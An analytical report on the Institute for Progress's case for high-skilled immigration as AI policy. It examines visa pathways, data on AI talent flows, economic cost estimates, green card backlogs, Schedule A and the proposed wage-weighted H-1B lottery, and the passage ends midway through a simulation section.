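# The Institute for Progress's case for high-skilled immigration as AI policy

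## Why IFP treats immigration as AI policy

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a non-partisan think tank in Washington that works on innovation policy. In March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for an AI Action Plan, the Institute for Progress (2025) submitted six priorities. One was attracting "superstar AI talent"; the others were data centres, open-source models, research on reliability, government testing of models and export controls on chips. IFP argues that the United States leads in AI because so many of the world's best technical people move there to study and work, and that its visa rules drive some of them away and waste the skills of others.

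Jeremy Neufeld directs IFP's immigration policy. IFP's team page, *High-Skilled Immigration*, lists Amy Nice as distinguished immigration counsel and Violet Buxton-Walsh as immigration fellow. Divyansh Kaushik, who has a doctorate in AI from Carnegie Mellon University, is an outside ally who has changed jobs several times. His IFP author page, *Divyansh Kaushik*, lists him as an associate director at the Federation of American Scientists. In February 2024, he and Neufeld wrote a study of talent flows for the National Academies. Later that year he gave the Senate energy committee his *Written Testimony of Dr. Divyansh Kaushik* as a senior fellow at American Policy Ventures. A later biography from the Narotam Sekhsaria Foundation describes him as a vice president at Beacon Global Strategies, advising technology companies on national security.

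### From student visa to green card

*Written Testimony of Jeremy Neufeld* (2026), given to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, describes the path most skilled immigrants follow as a funnel. Each year 350,000 to 400,000 new foreign students enter on F-1 visas, which have no annual cap. After finishing their degrees, 54% of F-1 graduates use Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets them work for a year, or up to three years in STEM fields (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). To stay longer, most need an employer to sponsor them for an H-1B, the main temporary visa for graduate-level jobs. Congress caps new H-1Bs for most private employers at 85,000 a year, including 20,000 for people with US advanced degrees, and in 2025 employers submitted more than 358,000 registrations for those places. Universities and certain research bodies are exempt from the cap. An H-1B normally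 lasts at most six years, unless the holder already has an approved petition for a green card (permanent residence). The government issues only about 120,000 employment-based green cards a year, and spouses and children count against that number, so fewer than half go to the workers themselves. More than a million approved petitions are now in the backlog.

### The argument

Neufeld's case has five steps. Leadership in AI depends on a small number of very able people. Many of them are born abroad. They reach the United States mostly as students. Visa rules then push some of them out and keep others from founding or joining young companies. Rival governments, especially China's, are trying to hire them.

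*Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) is the fullest version of the argument for AI in particular. Neufeld wrote it with Matthias Oschinski and Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the immigration lawyer Sophie Alcorn. They filed it with the government on 15 March 2025, the same day IFP filed its own submission. The paper's eleven recommendations are all addressed to the administration.

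Five of the proposals aim to make immigration faster: putting AI jobs on Schedule A (the Labor Department's list of shortage occupations), simplifying labor certification for advanced AI researchers, letting people renew visas without leaving the country, processing foreign entrepreneurs' applications faster, and giving visa officers AI tools. Three are meant to attract founders and researchers by letting holders of the O-1A visa for extraordinary ability plan to settle in the United States, letting their spouses work, and issuing more than 300,000 green cards that past governments left unused. The rest concern national security and include clarifying export-control guidance for immigrant inventors, using all 100 visas reserved for defence research, and creating a government recruiting programme called Project Paperclip 2.0.

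### Are the people really scarce?

Oschinski and his co-authors point to computer research scientists, whose numbers in the United States grew by 73% between 2015 and 2019 while their average pay rose by 27%, four times as fast as the national average. Pay and employment rising together is a sign of a shortage, though the data stop in 2019.

Neufeld relies on stories to support the larger claim that a few individuals can decide which country leads. The best is about Erdal Arikan, a Turkish engineer who trained at Caltech and MIT, could not get a green card and went home. There he invented polar codes, which the Chinese company Huawei built into its 5G technology. The story shows how much one person can matter, but it is weaker evidence about visas, because Huawei could still have used polar codes if Arikan had invented them in Massachusetts.

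The Chinese AI company DeepSeek further complicates IFP's case, because none of the core contributors to its R1 model held a degree from outside China, according to The Economist. Talent plainly mattered there too, but American visa policy had never affected it. In both documents, Neufeld also treats skilled people as the limiting input, without considering how far AI systems might take over researchers' work.

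### Where AI researchers come from

Kaushik told the Senate that 59% of top-tier AI researchers worked in the United States, while only 20% had earned their undergraduate degrees there. Those figures match data on researchers with papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, the best-known AI research conference, and the numbers have changed a great deal since then.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the 2019 and 2022 numbers, which come from a Paulson Institute project that uses the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for origin. KrASIA reported another 2022 figure from the same institute. The Economist then applied the method to 600 papers from the 2025 conference and also tracked how many Chinese graduates stay in China.

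| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First degree from China | 29% | nearly half | half |
| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Authors with a Chinese first degree who remained in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |
| US-based authors with a Chinese first degree | 27% | 38% | about 35% |

So the United States still depends on foreigners, and on Chinese graduates in particular. Among US-based authors in 2025, as many had a Chinese first degree as an American one. But the US share of the world's top authors has fallen by almost half. The conference has grown enormously, so that share could have fallen without anyone leaving, even if the number of US-based authors rose.

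The Economist adds that NeurIPS papers probably overstate China's strength in AI, because Chinese academics need conference papers for promotion while American companies increasingly keep their research secret. Its journalists also looked at 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, and found that 15% had a degree from a Chinese institution.

The doctoral figures in *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* are also dated. They cover 2015 to 2017, when foreign nationals earned more than half of US STEM doctorates. *Brain Freeze* (Clemens, Neufeld and Nice 2026) gives 43.6% for 2023, but it counts only people without permanent residence, so the two figures do not establish a decline. Immigrants made up 49% of doctorate holders working in STEM jobs in 2023.

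### What founder counts can show

IFP relies heavily on counts of immigrant founders. The March 2025 report's figure of "two-thirds of the top AI startups" comes from CSET's *Most of America's "Most Promising" AI Startups Have Immigrant Founders*, which analysed Forbes magazine's 2019 list of 50 promising AI companies. A month after the March report, IFP repeated the analysis with the 2025 list in *Most of America's Top AI Companies Were Founded by Immigrants* (2025). Of the 42 US companies on that list, 25, or 60%, had at least one immigrant founder. Nine founders came from India and eight from China.

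The proportion is similar outside AI. Immigrants had founded or co-founded 455 (59%) of 775 private companies worth a billion dollars or more, according to a National Foundation for American Policy count reported by The American Bazaar (2026). The foundation's 2022 edition, which Neufeld quoted to Congress, put the share at 55%.

The standard of "at least one immigrant founder" is easier to meet when companies have several founders. The 50 companies of 2019 had 125 founders, an average of two and a half each. If immigrants founded companies exactly in proportion to their 16% share of the population, roughly 35% of companies with teams that size would still qualify. CSET also found that 53 of the 125 founders, or 42%, were immigrants. This figure is more useful because it can be compared directly with the 16% population share, and it is still far higher.

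A count of this kind can't show what would have happened without the immigrants. OpenAI counts as immigrant-founded because its founders include Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba. If those three had not immigrated, the other founders might have started it anyway or started something worse, or Sutskever might have built a rival in another country.

Better evidence comes from places where the number of foreign graduates changed for unrelated reasons. Clemens and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Beine, Peri and Raux, who found that more foreign master's graduates led to more start-ups, and that about a third of the increase came from businesses with US-born owners. If immigrants were mainly taking natives' places, the number of start-ups with US-born owners should have fallen. But the study covers start-ups in general, and IFP cites no equivalent study of frontier AI companies.

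### Coming, staying and leaving

The claim that universities are the main way into the country is well supported. CSET estimated that 72% of the immigrant founders on the 2019 list first came on student visas, and Neufeld cites a figure of 75% from a study of venture-backed companies.

New international enrolment at US universities fell by 17% in autumn 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the last year alone, which means it had fallen by a little under half before last year. Fortune (2026) noted from the same data that more researchers still arrive than leave. Newer restrictions and better jobs elsewhere are more likely causes of such a sudden drop in arrivals than caps that Congress set decades ago.

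People who have already settled mostly stay. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at US institutions in 2019 and found 87 of them still at US institutions in 2025. Ten had gone to Chinese employers and three to other countries. (One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models many American start-ups now use, so a small number of departures can still matter a lot.)

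This weakens an argument that relies heavily on green card waits, at least for Chinese researchers. It is weaker evidence about Indians, who wait longer. *Brain Freeze* estimates their wait for a green card at about 12 years, against about five for Chinese applicants. Among foreign STEM graduates at all levels, the share who stay is much lower. Eight years after the degree, 38% are still in the country, as are 60–65% of those with doctorates.

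Visas are one of several reasons people with AI doctorates leave the United States. In a CSET survey, a third of those who had left called immigration constraints highly relevant to their decision. Neufeld also cites a 2018 study in which each extra year of waiting for a green card cut the retention of new PhDs by more than five percentage points.

The evidence that visas keep people out of start-ups is stronger. Only 7% of foreign-born PhDs work in research roles at start-ups, compared with 16% of their US-born peers. Foreign doctoral students in STEM report more interest in entrepreneurship than American ones do, so a lack of interest doesn't explain the gap. The H-1B rules are an obvious explanation, because a university can hire a foreign researcher at any time, while a small company has to enter the lottery.

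China has competed for scientists for years through programmes to bring them home, first Thousand Talents and now Qiming. Qiming offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. In March 2026, China's legislature adopted a five-year plan that includes an immigration system for foreign technical talent. The Economist found that 28% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned to China by 2025, up from 12% in 2019.

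A 2026 update from the Hoover Institution on 356 DeepSeek authors found that most of those who had trained in the United States went home, however long they had stayed. Because the sample includes only people who worked for a Chinese company, it will contain a disproportionate number of returnees. The early-career returnees who spoke to The Economist mentioned good jobs and being near family, which an American visa cannot provide.

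### The cost estimate in *Brain Freeze*

In a paper commissioned by the National Academies, Michael Clemens and two coauthors try to estimate the cost to the whole economy of losing foreign graduates. Clemens is an economist at George Mason University who acknowledges support from the Peterson Institute and from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. His coauthors, Neufeld and Nice, work at IFP.

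Their headline is that a lasting one-third cut in foreign STEM graduates entering the US workforce would shrink the high-skill STEM workforce by about 6% and cost $240–481 billion a year. The calculation is short:

- In 2023 the country had 7.84 million STEM workers with at least a bachelor's degree, and 1.46 million of them were immigrants with US degrees. Removing a third of that group shrinks the total by 6.2%.
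- High-skill STEM workers are 4.7% of the labour force, so the loss equals 0.29 percentage points of it.
- A 2015 study of US cities by Peri, Shih and Sparber implies that each such point is worth 0.27 to 0.54 points of productivity growth a year. Growth therefore slows by 0.08 to 0.16 points.
- After ten years GDP is 0.79% to 1.57% smaller. In an economy of $30.4 trillion, that is the $240–481 billion.

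The one-third cut is an assumption, which the authors call conservative. In a survey by IFP and NAFSA, an association of international educators, prospective students put their likelihood of enrolling in the United States at 67%, and at 48% if OPT disappeared. The 611 respondents came through recruitment platforms, and their answers about a hypothetical rule are a rough guide to what they would do.

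The authors also reach a similar figure by supposing that the government abolishes OPT and that half of those who now move from OPT to a work visa find another way to get one. That gives a cut of 35%. (Their table has a mismatch between the number and the percentage of STEM graduates who go from OPT to an H-1B. Using the numbers, the cut comes to about 31%, so little hangs on it.)

The timing looks like a bigger problem. The GDP calculation applies the whole 6.2% workforce shortfall from the first year, but the shortfall would take decades to reach that size, as the cut worked its way through every age group. If it built up evenly over 20 years, the loss after ten years would be about a quarter as large by the same method, which is still roughly $60–120 billion a year. Applying a result about cities to a country is also somewhat risky, since part of one city's gain may be another city's loss.

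Workers trained abroad could take the H-1Bs that foreign students no longer used. The paper argues that this probably would not make up the loss, because when the government extended OPT in 2008 and the number of STEM graduates on it grew sixfold, arrivals of H-1B workers from abroad did not fall systematically. It acknowledges that this evidence is indirect and "not definitive". The evidence on American students is stronger. Most studies find no sign that foreign students displace them nationally, although some find displacement at the most selective universities, where the number of places is fixed.

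The estimate covers every STEM field, from civil engineering to statistics, so it supports a general case for keeping foreign graduates but provides little evidence about who leads in AI.

### Project Paperclip 2.0 and the risk of spying

Most of IFP's proposals would make immigration easier for people who apply, but Project Paperclip 2.0 would have the government seek out recruits itself. It is named after the programme that brought German scientists to America after the Second World War. Oschinski and his co-authors suggest that the Defense Department might look for people "at Chinese AI labs who would be valuable to poach for defense purposes".

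Neufeld gives the details in *Launching Project Paperclip 2.0 to Recruit Top Scientists*, a chapter of a policy playbook that IFP published with three other think tanks. An Office of Talent Assessment, in the Defense or State Department, would keep a database of leading foreign researchers in fields such as AI, quantum computing and semiconductors. It would vet the most promising and try to persuade them to move by offering help with jobs, housing and schools. Congress would set aside 80 green cards a year for them, plus more for their families. Neufeld sees a double benefit because the rival loses each researcher the United States recruits. In his 2026 testimony, he again proposes the office and the 80 green cards but does not mention Chinese labs.

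The obvious objection is that the programme might let in spies, and much of the support for this objection comes from IFP's own side. Kaushik told the Senate that China's 2017 intelligence law obliges citizens to assist state intelligence work, so even a well-meaning researcher could be legally required to pass on secrets. IFP stated in its submission to the White House that foreign nationals have already stolen trade secrets from leading AI labs.

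Neufeld replies that a government that actively recruits people can choose low-risk candidates, unlike a system that waits for applications. He would add counterintelligence staff, but warns that a "culture of suspicion" would put off good candidates. Kaushik also argues for targeted measures, "a scalpel" rather than "a sledgehammer", and quotes a former counterintelligence chief's view that 99.9% of Chinese students in the United States are there legitimately.

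Suspicion does cause harm. Sheehan and Zhuang describe a series of indictments of Chinese researchers, many of which failed, and a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

But the 99.9% refers to students at large. Someone the Pentagon wants for their work at a Chinese AI lab is much more likely to be a target for pressure from Beijing, especially if they have relatives in China. Neufeld's answer also depends on being able to tell who is low-risk, but the "observable characteristics" that would predict a security risk are among the things he wants government research centres to work out. At 80 people a year, officials could at least examine each case closely. His answer is much more convincing for a Turkish or Indian engineer like Arikan than for a researcher hired away from a Chinese lab.

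## Green cards, the O-1 visa and the shortage list

Congress set the limits on employment-based green cards in 1990 and has not changed them since. The total is about 140,000 a year, of which roughly 120,000 go to three categories of workers, with about 40,000 each: EB-1 for the most accomplished, EB-2 for people with advanced degrees or exceptional ability, and EB-3 for most other workers. Each country of birth also has the same limit, regardless of its population. People born in India and China wait longest because far more of them apply.

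An applicant's place in the queue depends on a priority date, usually the day the employer applied for labor certification. Every month the State Department publishes a cut-off for each category and country, and only people with earlier dates can get a green card. NoticeWatch's *Visa Bulletin priority dates* (2026) gives these cut-offs for November 2026:

| Category | India | China | Most other countries |
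| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EB-1 | February 2023 | August 2023 | no queue |
| EB-2 | November 2013 | October 2021 | April 2025 |
| EB-3 | January 2014 | January 2022 | June 2024 |

India's cutoff dates did not move in December, according to Business Today's *US Visa Bulletin December 2026* (2026). Indians at the front of the EB-2 queue have now waited 13 years.

Sometimes a category closes altogether. UT Southwestern's *July 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026) shows no EB-2 green cards available to Indians in July, and Morgan Lewis' *US Department of State Releases August 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026) reported the same for August. Green cards became available again in October, when the new fiscal year began. Most other nationalities had no EB-2 queue in July, but by November theirs was 19 months long.

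The cut-offs show how long people at the front have waited, and someone joining now could wait much longer. Neufeld (2025), in *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy*, a paper for the Aspen Economic Strategy Group, puts the expected EB-2 wait for Indians at over 100 years. His projections come from a Congressional Research Service report published in March 2020, too early to account for the unused family green cards that temporarily raised the employment total during the pandemic. People also leave the queue by giving up, marrying citizens or qualifying in another category. The same report projected that EB-1 waits for Indians and Chinese would grow by ten years between 2020 and 2030. No increase that large has appeared yet, as the Indians now at the front of the EB-1 queue joined it less than four years ago.

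### Temporary visas do the recruiting

In 2023, 75% of employment-based green cards went to people already in the United States. Neufeld concludes that the country uses student, exchange and work visas to find skilled people and green cards to keep them. The J-1 exchange visa alone brings in about 100,000 people a year in high-skilled categories, and nearly all postdoctoral researchers at US institutions hold one.

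More green cards would bring in few new people directly, but would mainly affect who stays and what they can do. An H-1B holder who changes jobs needs a new employer willing to file the paperwork and go through labor certification again. A child who turns 21 before the family's green cards arrive loses legal status. Waiting for a green card also delays citizenship, which matters for defense work because security clearances generally go only to citizens.

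Neufeld also cites a 2019 study by Amuedo-Dorantes and Furtado, who found that foreign graduates became more likely to work in universities, even outside their own field, once the H-1B cap started to bind in 2004. The study is good evidence that visa rules change careers, but it concerns the H-1B cap, not the green card queue.

### EB-1

EB-1 has three categories, none of which requires labor certification. EB-1A is for people of extraordinary ability, meaning those who have risen to the very top of their field. EB-1B is for outstanding professors and researchers, and EB-1C is for certain executives and managers of multinational companies.

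A well-known AI researcher can use EB-1A or EB-1B, but a promising one who has just finished a doctorate usually can't. Indians and Chinese who qualify still have to queue. Neufeld partly blames EB-1C, which draws on the same 40,000 places and which staffing companies such as Infosys and Cognizant increasingly use for their managers. He would restrict EB-1C to top executives and move other managers to EB-2 or EB-3. He doesn't estimate how many places this would free, so it is hard to tell how much it would shorten the wait. He also suggests that Congress could exempt EB-1A from the caps, which would remove the queue for people with extraordinary ability.

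### The national interest waiver

Most EB-2 applicants need a job offer and labor certification. The national interest waiver removes both requirements. Officers at USCIS, the agency that decides petitions, ask whether the person's work is in the national interest, whether the person is well placed to advance it, and whether the country would benefit even without a labor market test.

For years, lawyers saw little difference between how officers judged the waiver and EB-1A, so they prepared huge files for both. In January 2022, USCIS published guidance that made an advanced degree in a critical technology count in an applicant's favour on all three questions. The February 2024 edition of the White House's list of those technologies had 18 fields, including AI. A year after the guidance, USCIS also began offering waiver decisions within 45 business days for an extra fee, instead of the usual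 10 to 12 months.

Institute for Progress' *Updates to the National Interest Waiver process* (2024) compares the years before and after:

| STEM petitions in EB-2 | Fiscal year 2019 | Fiscal year 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All petitions filed | 59,100 | 53,960 |
| With a national interest waiver | 9,260 | 20,950 |
| Waiver petitions denied | 320 | 2,120 |
| Other petitions denied | 670 | 280 |

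The total fell slightly, so the guidance seems mostly to have moved people from employer sponsorship to the waiver. Denials rose much faster than filings. As a share of the petitions filed in the same year, waiver denials went from about 3.5% to 10%, while denials of other STEM petitions stayed around 1%. (This is a rough measure, because some decisions concern petitions from the year before.)

Two of the article's co-authors are immigration lawyers who tried shorter petitions for clients with STEM doctorates. USCIS approved every one without asking for more evidence. But the lawyers chose the cases, and the article warns that a degree alone is not enough and that officers may respond to weak petitions by becoming stricter. USCIS had revised its policy manual again by February 2025, when Clark Hill's *USCIS Policy Manual Update and Recent Trends in EB-2 National Interest Waiver* (2025) appeared.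 IFP's denial figures stop in September 2023, so they can't show whether officers have become stricter under the current administration.

IFP wants the National Science Foundation to draw up a list of key technologies every three years. Officers would presume that work on these technologies qualifies for the national interest waiver, which is a stronger advantage than the weight they now give a relevant degree. The list would make decisions more predictable for AI researchers, but the waiver only gets a person into the EB-2 queue sooner. An Indian researcher who skips 18 months of labor certification still has more than a decade to wait, usually on a temporary visa tied to an employer.

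Neufeld would go further and move the waiver into EB-1. This would be difficult because workers' families use more than half of the green cards, so 20,950 successful applicants would need over 40,000, all of EB-1's annual share. Unless Congress also raised the cap, the move could create an EB-1 queue for countries that don't have one.

### The O-1A

The O-1A, the temporary visa for extraordinary ability, has no annual cap, and the government issues about 10,000 a year. It lasts three years, and holders can then renew it a year at a time indefinitely, so it suits people facing a long green card queue.

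Guidance from January 2022 also made it easier to use this kind of record in a new job. Officers deciding whether someone will work in their "area of extraordinary ability" now look for skills and knowledge shared between the person's past work and the new job (KPMG, 2022). That should help a researcher who leaves a university to start a company.

Many founders still can't qualify for the O-1A until their company has succeeded, though they need the visa to start it. They also have to convince both USCIS and a consular officer. Some temporary visas allow "dual intent", meaning that the holder may openly plan to settle in the United States. The O-1A has what *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* calls "quasi-dual intent", and consulates have refused founders who couldn't prove that they did not intend to immigrate. The paper recommends changing the regulations and the State Department's manual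 to give O-1A holders full dual intent.

It also recommends work permits for the spouses of O-1 holders, who are often highly skilled themselves. Both changes look modest and well aimed, since neither lowers the standard for the visa or runs into a cap. But they don't help talented people who have no track record yet. Neufeld proposes that the government recruit those people, along the lines of Project Paperclip 2.0.

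### How Schedule A works

An employer who sponsors someone for an ordinary EB-2 or EB-3 green card goes through labor certification first:

1. The employer asks the Labor Department for the prevailing wage, which is the average pay of similar workers in the area. In August 2024 the department was handling requests that were eight to eleven months old.
2. The employer advertises the job through the state workforce agency, in newspapers and in other ways, such as job fairs.
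3. If no minimally qualified US worker is available, the employer applies for certification. Processing takes about 200 days.
4. The employer then petitions USCIS, and the worker waits for a green card.

Labor certification took 400 to 560 days in fiscal year 2024. Most of the workers being sponsored are already in the country on temporary visas, so employers are often advertising jobs that those workers already do.

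Schedule A lets employers skip the advertising and the individual certification, because the Labor Department has already decided that the occupation is short of workers. Employers still have to pay the prevailing wage, and the worker has to join the queue for a green card.

When the department created the list in 1965, it covered many scientists and engineers. Officials removed groups over the following decades, partly because of lobbying against particular kinds of foreign workers, such as doctors. The department last updated the list substantially in 1991, and since then nurses and physical therapists have been the only shortage occupations on it. The list also includes a little-understood provision for people of exceptional ability in the sciences or arts.

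### Choosing occupations by numbers

In December 2023, the Institute for Progress proposed a way to update the list without relying on employers' complaints. Its Help Wanted Index ranks about 400 occupations on each of ten measures:

- growth in median pay over one year and over three years
- growth in employment over one year, and in paid hours over three
- job vacancies per worker
- unemployment now and three years earlier
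- the share of people not working, including those not looking for work
- how often workers change jobs
- how much the occupation pays after adjusting for age, sex, region and industry

An occupation's score is the simple average of its ten rankings. The department would add occupations from the top until the list covered a target share of the workforce. That share would equal the proportion of workers in occupations with unemployment below 1.8%, so the list would shrink in a recession. With 2021 data, the list would cover about 8% of the workforce and include 28 occupations, which together account for 6% of labor certification applications.

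The results are awkward for IFP's AI argument. Electrical engineers, physicists and surgeons make the list, but so do procurement clerks, chiropractors and human resources assistants. Physical therapists would come off it. IFP acknowledges that AI researchers don't qualify. It says the index leaves out the benefits some workers bring to the rest of society, and it calls a need for more such workers a "social demand shortage".

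That better describes the case for AI researchers, but it requires a different legal argument. The statute requires that there be too few able, willing, qualified and available workers, and that hiring foreigners not harm the pay and conditions of similar US workers. It never uses the word "shortage", and IFP thinks the department could reasonably read "too few" to mean too few for society's needs. If a court disagreed, the department would need ordinary labour market evidence to list AI researchers, which IFP's own index did not provide.

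Special handling avoids this problem because it depends on the individual. Universities hiring teachers can already use their normal competitive search as the labour market test, and they may choose the best candidate even if a minimally qualified American applies. IFP wants the Labor Department to extend these rules to employers hiring advanced AI researchers. The department would have to define "exceptional ability in the sciences", which it has never done.

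### The attempt to update the list

President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 asked the Labor Department to look at updating Schedule A. On 21 December, the department asked the public how it should identify shortages and whether to add STEM jobs. It had received 2,036 replies by the time comments closed in May 2024.

The Institute for Progress analysed the replies that October and counted 151 that cited sources or made substantive arguments. Of these, 53% supported an update and 47% opposed one. Supporters included the Bipartisan Policy Center (2024), which wanted an index like IFP's combined with an independent advisory body and a new list every two years. *Schedule A*, a 2024 submission to a Labor Department advisory council, urged the council to press for a formal assessment of the replies before the end of the year.

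The list had still not changed in March 2025, when IFP asked the new administration to add AI occupations. President Trump had revoked Biden's order in January. Neufeld's Aspen paper leaves Schedule A out of its proposed reforms, and IFP's publications in 2026 have dealt with prevailing wages, fees and a tax exemption.

### "Employers could raise pay"

The Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, and the Economic Policy Institute, which is close to organised labour, both opposed the update. They doubted that a shortage exists when employers could attract more people by raising pay, and they wanted the department to look mainly at wages. The Center for Immigration Studies added that low unemployment can hide people who have given up looking for work, and that officials should check how many Americans with relevant degrees work in other fields. The Economic Policy Institute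 (2024) pointed to mass layoffs by STEM employers and warned that a longer list would remove the labour market test for many more jobs.

IFP accepts much of this. It agrees that employers often claim a shortage without raising pay, and its index ranks cooks, dishwashers and waiters in the bottom half of occupations. But it argues that some shortages last even when pay rises, because demand grows faster than people can complete the long training required. After reading the replies, it recommended giving wage trends much more weight and vacancies less. This was a significant concession, because only two of the ten equally weighted measures had tracked pay growth.

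The Economic Policy Institute also argued that the results depend too much on the assumptions. IFP tested this by choosing its settings at random 1,000 times. Electrical engineers, surgeons and physicists made the list in at least two-thirds of the runs, which suggests a stable core. IFP also stresses that 88% of occupations appeared in fewer than half of the runs, but that proves little, because any short list leaves out most occupations. Four-fifths of occupations made the list under at least one combination of settings. IFP answers that officials would choose the settings from evidence, but employers would still have strong reasons to lobby over them.

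Britain's Migration Advisory Committee recommended abolishing the country's shortage list in 2023, after finding that the lower salary threshold for listed jobs was hurting domestic workers. Schedule A doesn't lower the salary threshold, so the comparison is limited, but Britain's experience does show why the prevailing wage rules are very important.

Workers' rights groups suggested other protections based on the experiences of foreign nurses. Some staffing firms make nurses sign contracts that charge them over $100,000 if they leave early, and the groups want the department to forbid such terms and bar employers who use them. Other commenters proposed requiring five years of compliance with labor certification rules, or limiting Schedule A to Wage Levels 3 and 4, so that listed workers earn more than the median for their occupation. IFP highlights the first two ideas but objects to the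 wage limit because it would require employers to pay young immigrants more than Americans with the same experience. It suggests the department consider keeping ordinary labor certification for lower-level jobs.

### Faster queues and more places

Schedule A, special handling and the waiver all get people into the queue sooner, but none of them increases the number of green cards. When the queue is full, an engineer who gets an earlier priority date moves ahead of someone else. This does little to raise the total number of people who can stay, but it saves employers money and can be worthwhile if the engineer's work matters more.

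Abolishing the per-country limits wouldn't add green cards, so Neufeld opposes it. The Congressional Research Service projected that without the limits, the EB-2 wait in 2030 for applicants from most countries would rise from one year to 37. Neufeld would rather have Congress exempt STEM PhDs and people with job offers paying above a threshold, perhaps $200,000, from the caps. He would not give a green card to every foreign graduate, because colleges could then sell degrees to people who mainly wanted the visa. The American Institute of Physics (2022) reported that House Democrats included a cap exemption for STEM graduates in a 2022 bill, but the caps remain.

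*Strengthening America's AI Workforce* asserts that the administration can "recapture" the more than 300,000 unused green cards, adding places without a new law. It names no legal authority for this, although it cites a specific regulation for its proposal on renewing visas inside the country. Green card limits are annual, and the law already provides a formula for passing unused family green cards to the employment categories the following year. Congress passed laws to recapture old green cards in 2000 and 2005. The administration therefore probably needs Congress, and could expect a lawsuit if it tried to act alone.

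Even if Congress passed a law to provide 300,000 green cards, they would cover only about 150,000 workers, because family members would use the rest. The backlog is more than a million approved petitions. Few of the 150,000 would be AI researchers unless Congress reserved green cards for them, because the current system gives priority to whoever has waited longest.

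## How H-1B visas should be allotted

Most foreign graduates need an H-1B long before they can get a green card, and outside universities and research bodies, getting an H-1B has meant winning a lottery. The law requires the government to issue H-1Bs in the order employers file for them. USCIS, not Congress, came up with the lottery when too many petitions began arriving at once.

The H-1B lottery has two rounds. Everyone enters the first, which allots 65,000 visas. Anyone not selected who has an advanced degree from a US university enters the second, which allots another 20,000. Until 2026, everyone in a round had the same chance of selection. In April 2024, USCIS received 470,342 eligible registrations for the 85,000 visas.

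### What a random draw costs

In the Institute for Progress' *Talent Recruitment Roulette* (2025), Neufeld argues against allotting H-1B visas by lottery. A company that wants one particular researcher can enter that person once and usually loses. An outsourcing firm, which hires out IT staff to other businesses, can register thousands of largely interchangeable workers and place whichever ones win. Half of the thirty largest H-1B employers in 2021 were outsourcing firms.

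To see what other selection rules would have done, Neufeld used a freedom of information request to get records of about 513,000 approved petitions for fiscal years 2018 to 2023. Because the lottery is random, its winners are a fair sample of everyone who entered, so he drew from them to rebuild each year's pool of applicants. He then applied each rule to the pool and averaged the results of 20,000 runs.

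Lottery winners earned $97,000 on average. If USCIS had taken the best-paid applicants instead, the average would have been $137,000. Neufeld estimates that this would have raised the programme's contribution to GDP over the next decade from $128 billion a year to $242 billion, an 88% gain from the same number of visas.

Most of the gap between the 41% rise in pay and the 88% figure comes from how Neufeld projects starting pay. It grew faster among the top applicants than among lottery winners, and he extends both growth rates into the 2030s. His other steps explain little of the gap. He converts pay into output by dividing it by labour's share of national income (58%), assumes that each worker's pay grows 3% a year and that 10% of each cohort leaves the workforce annually, and adds spouses' earnings and a small saving on wasted recruitment.

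But the number of applicants was also growing in those years, so there were more high earners to select by ranking. Applications have since fallen sharply, so 41% is a safer estimate than 88%. GDP also includes the immigrants' own wages, so much of the gain would go to them. However, the model leaves out any effect on innovation, which Neufeld gives as a reason to think its estimate is conservative.

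### One to four entries

In September 2025 DHS proposed to keep the lottery but weight it by Wage Level. The Labor Department sets four Wage Levels for each occupation in each area, from entry-level to "fully competent". Under the proposal, a worker would get one entry for each level the offered salary reaches, from one entry at Level 1 to four at Level 4.

Suppose each entry has a 15% chance of winning. Someone with one entry loses 85% of the time. Someone with four entries loses all four with probability 0.85⁴, or 52%, and so wins 48% of the time. Two entries give a 28% chance and three give 39%. The real chances depend on how many people register and at which levels. Because other workers have extra entries, a Level 1 worker has a lower chance than in a plain lottery with the same applicants.

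The first Trump administration had issued a stricter rule in January 2021. It would have selected everyone at wage Level 4, then Level 3, and so on until the visas ran out, and USCIS expected none to be left for Level 1. A court threw the rule out because the acting secretary who approved it held office unlawfully, without deciding whether DHS may replace the lottery.

### IFP's objection

Wage Levels compare a worker only with others in the same occupation and area, so a Level 1 job can still pay very well. The immigration lawyer Vic Goel explained in the National Foundation for American Policy's *An Analysis of the Proposed Rule on H-1B Selection* (2025) that a Level 1 role is "simply an entry-level version of the occupation".

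On the day of the proposal, Neufeld published the Institute for Progress's *The "Wage Level" Mirage* (2025), with examples from real petitions. An acupuncturist paid $41,600 was at Level 3, while someone with a PhD joining OpenAI on $280,000 was at Level 2. The acupuncturist would therefore get three entries and the AI scientist two.

This comparison may make the rule look worse than it is, because the levels come from forms on which employers certify the minimum they must pay, while the rule uses the actual salary. An offer of $280,000 might well have reached Level 3 or 4.

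Later examples avoid the problem because they use salaries checked against the official thresholds. In its October comment to DHS, the Institute for Progress (2025) compared a paediatric surgeon in Pennsylvania earning $260,000, who would get one entry, with an acupuncturist in Ohio earning $68,000, who would get four. The Economic Innovation Group (2025), a bipartisan research and advocacy organisation, gave an example closer to AI, in which a computer research scientist in Seattle earning $210,000 would get half as many entries as a local acupuncturist earning $105,000.

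### Who would have gained

Neufeld then simulated the rule on a second set of records, which Bloomberg had obtained by suing DHS. The records cover registrations and petitions for fiscal years 2021 to 2024, and he linked them to the Wage Levels on employers' Labor Department forms. He assumed that employers would have registered the same people at the same salaries under any rule.

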